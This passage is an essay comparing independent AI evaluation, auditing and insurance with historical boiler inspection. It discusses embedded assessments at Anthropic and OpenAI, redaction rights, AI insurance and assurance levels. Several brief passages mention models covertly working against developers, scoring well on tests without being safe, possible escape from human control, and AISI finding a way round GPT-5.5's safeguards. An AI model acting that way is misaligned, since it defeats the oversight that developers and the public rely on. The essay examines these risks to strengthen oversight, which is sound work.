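METR, the nonprofit that studied AI research at Anthropic, had earlier reviewed part of the company's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the report, and that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but if a company vetoed a review, the public would probably never hear that it existed.

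The terms improved on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

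Such a right can be broad. In its November assessment, METR described it as a right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but not most of the evidence it found most informative. It could also say whether a finding depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

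In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access, but the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* were narrower.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
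| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating in training | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

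Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It sees the report before release and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings.

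The most important restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. The board committee would learn of a problem with such a model, but the public would not. An internal model can cause harm before the public has heard of it, for example by damaging the company's own systems or helping to train its successor badly.

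Most of the limits on Apollo concern its contact with OpenAI's employees. It can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Assessors have no access to the internal messaging system, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

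By early December, Apollo was warning that the limits might stop it from answering its main questions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called the right to say so publicly an essential part of the deal. That right has some value, because an inconclusive report is more useful if it explains why it is inconclusive.

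The 1914 code gave a steel buyer's inspector much better terms. He could freely enter the mill while it worked on the order, and the specification gave the mill no right to edit what he told the buyer. The code set these terms in advance, so he did not have to negotiate them.

He had two advantages that AI evaluators lack. His employer could refuse the plates, whereas an evaluator has no order to cancel and is chosen by the developer. A tension test also revealed nothing about how the mill made its steel, but evidence about an AI model often reveals that kind of information. For example, METR had come to assess the risk from AI speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic's competitors would also like to know how large that speedup is. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of past dealings described the same overlap and said it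 leads to arguments and redactions.

Reuters also reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed barring a team embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but evaluators would lose the kind of advantage HSB got from seeing thousands of boilers from many makers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise, with access to each company's most capable internal models. An evaluator who has seen four companies can tell whether a safeguard is unusually weak without relying on one company's account of what is normal.

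### What insurers know about losses

Evaluators don't pay if a model they approved causes harm. Insurers might, as HSB did for boilers, but most have not decided what they are insuring. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of the exposure is in older policies that never mention AI. Suppose an accountant's AI agent files a wrong tax return. The insurer may have to pay under a professional liability policy written before such agents existed, because the policy doesn't exclude them, even though the insurer never charged for the risk.

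Insurers have started to close this gap by excluding AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients have not checked. According to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), most insurers still don't say whether they cover AI, which could leave claims in dispute.

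A smaller group sells cover for AI by name:

- Cowbell offers a separate policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).
- Beazley has added cover for regulatory penalties and for shutting down an AI system voluntarily, as Recamara (2026), in *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*, reports. Cover for shutdowns is a clever idea, because an owner who loses money by stopping a faulty system has a reason to keep it running.
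- Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor all of a client's AI agents, block bad actions and insure what risk remains, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This is close to HSB's original combination of inspection and insurance.

The head of HSB's cyber insurance practice argued in October that attacks using AI should stay within ordinary cyber cover, according to *You can't really separate them* (Snape, 2026). Criminals using AI are a different risk from a business's own agent making an expensive mistake.

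Demand for AI insurance is uncertain. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which over 90 percent of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to advanced AI. But Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance firm CRC Specialty, sees harder conversations once clients have to budget for it, and Snape (2026) suggests in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* that demand may not grow until losses occur. Boiler insurance had a similar start, since Hartford businessmen founded HSB twelve years after the Fales & Gray explosion killed people in their city.

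Ordinary AI failures should give insurers something to count fairly soon, but rare ones will not. In 1869 HSB had about 2,500 boilers under its care, so a year without an explosion would have been good evidence that each boiler's yearly risk was below about 1 in 800. If three AI developers each operated for five years without a catastrophe, the yearly risk for each could still plausibly be as high as 18 percent, because that is only fifteen years of operation in total.

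A second problem is that one failure can affect many clients at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If an insurer has 1,000 clients and the three companies share that 80 percent equally, about 270 clients depend on each company. One faulty update could bring 270 claims in the same week. Fitch's plants did not explode together, so premiums from a hundred of them could pay for one explosion. The insurer would also learn little about how often such updates happen, since all 270 claims came from one event.

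Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool incident records in a shared database, and governments to make companies disclose severe incidents. HSB did not need such an arrangement in its first years because it was the only American boiler insurer until 1883. AI insurers each start with a fragment of the incident records, and those records go out of date as the technology changes.

### Common rules

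Many organisations are working on AI testing, but few prescribe a test. NIST, the US standards institute formerly called the National Bureau of Standards, outlined a testing standard in 2025. It did not expect the draft to recommend specific methods because the technology and the ways of testing it were changing so quickly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of the big developers, described how its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate".

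The nearest equivalent to the National Board is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). It brings together the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, to build internationally recognised ways of measuring advanced AI. It has completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which AISI hopes will make their results easier to compare. Comparable methods are necessary, but boiler inspectors went further in 1921, when states began to rely on a shared examination. No member seems to have agreed to accept another's test of a model in place of its own. China is not a member, although anyone can download the leading Chinese models.

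Laws mostly leave the choice of test to the developer. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but does not specify those protocols. The closest equivalent to the ASME stamp is the act's CE mark for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The mark lets the maker sell a system in every member state. As in 1914, the maker usually applies it after checking its own work. The mark does not certify that a general model lacks dangerous abilities.

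American states have focused on making developers write and publish safety policies. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026) described an Illinois bill that would add a check on whether companies followed those policies. The inspector would still measure each company against its own rules, as if every boiler maker had chosen its own factor of safety.

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic, a signatory. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as keeping its commitments under the accord. But a pledge to work with evaluators does not settle what they should test. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

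Evaluators have begun to standardise their own working conditions. Transluce will describe its access at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions an evaluator needs. If others do the same, readers could at least compare how much each evaluator could see. Linking certification to insurance could give developers another reason to submit to common rules. Trout and colleagues want insurers to look more favourably on clients with a good audit against a recognised standard.

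The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the shortage of rules has a deeper cause. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could verify, and good scores may only show that training taught a model to do well on the tests. Cotra's remedy is to publish the evidence, since nobody can build a standard on private judgment. On that view, the redactions in METR's report keep other researchers from working out a better method, as well as making the report less credible.

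### How a certificate would lapse

The example boiler would have the same plates in 1924 as in 1914, though they might have rusted. An AI developer, however, can replace a model, its safeguards or its tools in an afternoon, and customers may not notice.

AISI ran into this problem in April 2026, when it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After six hours of expert work, it found a general method for getting round them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer reported that AISI could not properly test the final version. AISI had therefore examined different safeguards from those in the version customers would use, and the evidence about the new ones came from OpenAI.

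Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Suppose an auditor certifies that a shop's AI agent cannot refund more than $500 without a person's approval. The certificate lists the model, the payment system and the approval step as assumptions. If the shop later connects the agent to a second payment system that has no approval step, the certificate lapses that day, even though the model hasn't changed.

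If the shop's only change had been a newer model, the finding might still have held, because ordinary software enforces the limit whatever the model does. A certificate that depends on the model behaving well would need a new test after every update. This is a practical reason to certify controls outside the model first, much as boiler rules relied on a safety valve as well as a careful engineer.

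Someone has to notice when an AI system changes, and Brundage and colleagues suggest checking at three speeds. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, at intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. Software would continuously monitor changes in settings and behaviour. Boiler rules had simple versions of the first two. They required a yearly inspection and lowered the pressure limit on a boiler that did not meet the code if it was sold and moved.

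The main difficulty is how long an inspection result stays valid. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and Trout and colleagues say the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles in about that time. At that rate, the newest agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a yearly certificate like California's. That alone would not make an old model more dangerous, but the agents around it and the people attacking it would have better tools.

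### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026, before the new access agreements. Some of them worked at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so people who would carry out the audits helped to design them. The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a safe model can still do damage if the company lets someone steal it or ignores its safety staff.

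The proposal grades audits by how far a reader can rely on them. The grades are called AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system, relying heavily on the company's information | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More about the whole company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
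| AAL-3 | More still, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's access at Anthropic looks like a move towards AAL-2. Transluce's pilot is nearer AAL-1, and Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like".

The assurance levels would stop a developer presenting a quick review as a thorough one, but a low level would have no consequences unless someone imposed them. California let an unstamped boiler into the state only with a factor of safety of 6 instead of 5, so a boiler about which less was known needed thicker plate or a lower pressure. AI has no agreed safety margin to increase in this way. A regulator could limit a model with a low assurance level to less sensitive uses, or a government could refuse to buy it. Brundage and colleagues recommend making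 audits part of public purchasing.

They also want someone to check the auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an audit job and a developer. Standard contracts would stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. An accreditation scheme would license auditors by speciality, and a new nonprofit, whose standards the government would approve, could withdraw a licence. The proposal is modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, but the National Board would be nearly as good a model. The National Board got its power from its members' jobs as chief inspectors of states and cities, so governments would have to back the new body with their own authority.

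### From expert tests to monitoring

Insurers usually sell a little coverage at first, then more as they learn from claims how likely losses are. Trout and colleagues think AI changes too quickly for this, since last year's claims involve older agents. They would instead have the insurer test the client's system and use the score in place of loss records.

An insurer now typically sends a questionnaire in which the client describes its own safeguards. Under the proposal, experts would measure how well the agent performs, attack it as a criminal would, and in some cases deliberately break parts of the surrounding system to see how the agent copes. The insurer would use the results to decide whether to offer cover and how much to charge. A shared rating schedule, like those fire insurers use, would turn the findings into a price the same way for every client.

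Expert tests are expensive and soon become outdated, so monitoring would then develop in two stages. In the first, auditors make quick, frequent checks against a standard and revise the standard as they find gaps. In the second, insurers work with cloud companies and model developers, which already handle the agents' traffic. These companies could continuously check whether a client had kept its safeguards on, so the insurer would not have to send an expert each time.

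Setting premiums by test score is the weak step, because it works only if clients with better scores have smaller losses, and the scores are hard to repeat. HSB had a similar problem with defects that its inspectors called dangerous, and it could have compared those labels with later explosions among the same boilers. AI insurers could compare scores with claims in the same way, which is a good reason to build the shared database early. The second stage also relies on developers to report on controls around their own models, so a developer whose faulty update caused losses would hold much of the evidence about them.

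*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurance cover with limits in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and insurers and brokers also contributed, so they stand to gain if clients believe the prediction. They admit, however, that agents are currently becoming harder to insure because their abilities are improving faster than their reliability.

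### Is the boiler a fair comparison?

A critic could accept all of this and still say that boilers are the wrong model for AI inspection. Nobody wanted a boiler to explode; owners overloaded safety valves to save money or trouble, and a good inspector could catch them. Some people who attack an AI model's safeguards do want to cause harm, and they will keep trying until they find a gap. Testing a boiler at one and a half times its working pressure gives useful evidence about ordinary use, but no similar test can cover everything an intelligent attacker might try, especially one who also has AI.

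The scale of possible losses is also different. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. They do not think ordinary insurance can cover the worst losses, and suggest a mutual fund among developers, bonds whose investors lose money in a catastrophe, and government guarantees. These arrangements would weaken the incentive that made HSB careful, since an insurer has less reason to inspect closely if someone else will pay for the largest losses.

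The leading AI models also come from only a few companies. By 1924, 75 firms could register boilers with the National Board, and a state that rejected one could still buy from the others. A government that refuses the leading AI models gives up abilities that its rivals will use. The few AI companies also hold most of the evidence and much of the expertise, so they have more influence over a standard than any boiler maker had.

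Boiler inspection began before the parties understood the problem, so Cotra's point that the science is young was just as true of boilers then. HSB began inspecting in 1866, the same year that a Leicester jury blamed an explosion on gas, and the code came nearly 50 years later. In between, insurers collected records, makers argued over drafts and several states set their own rules. HSB's published counts helped the science mature.

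This is a good reason to begin now with failures that are frequent and cheap, such as wrong refunds or broken code, where insurers can compare test scores with claims. It is a much weaker answer for catastrophes, because boiler engineers learned from explosions throughout those 50 years. It also assumes there is time, and Cotra reports that some researchers and industry leaders already think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing development.

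The small number of AI developers could make inspection rules quicker to adopt, though. Supporters of the boiler code had to win over legislatures one at a time, and Alabama had no boiler law until 2000. Access terms binding just three AI companies would cover most of the models that businesses use. Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them and how to protect their independence.
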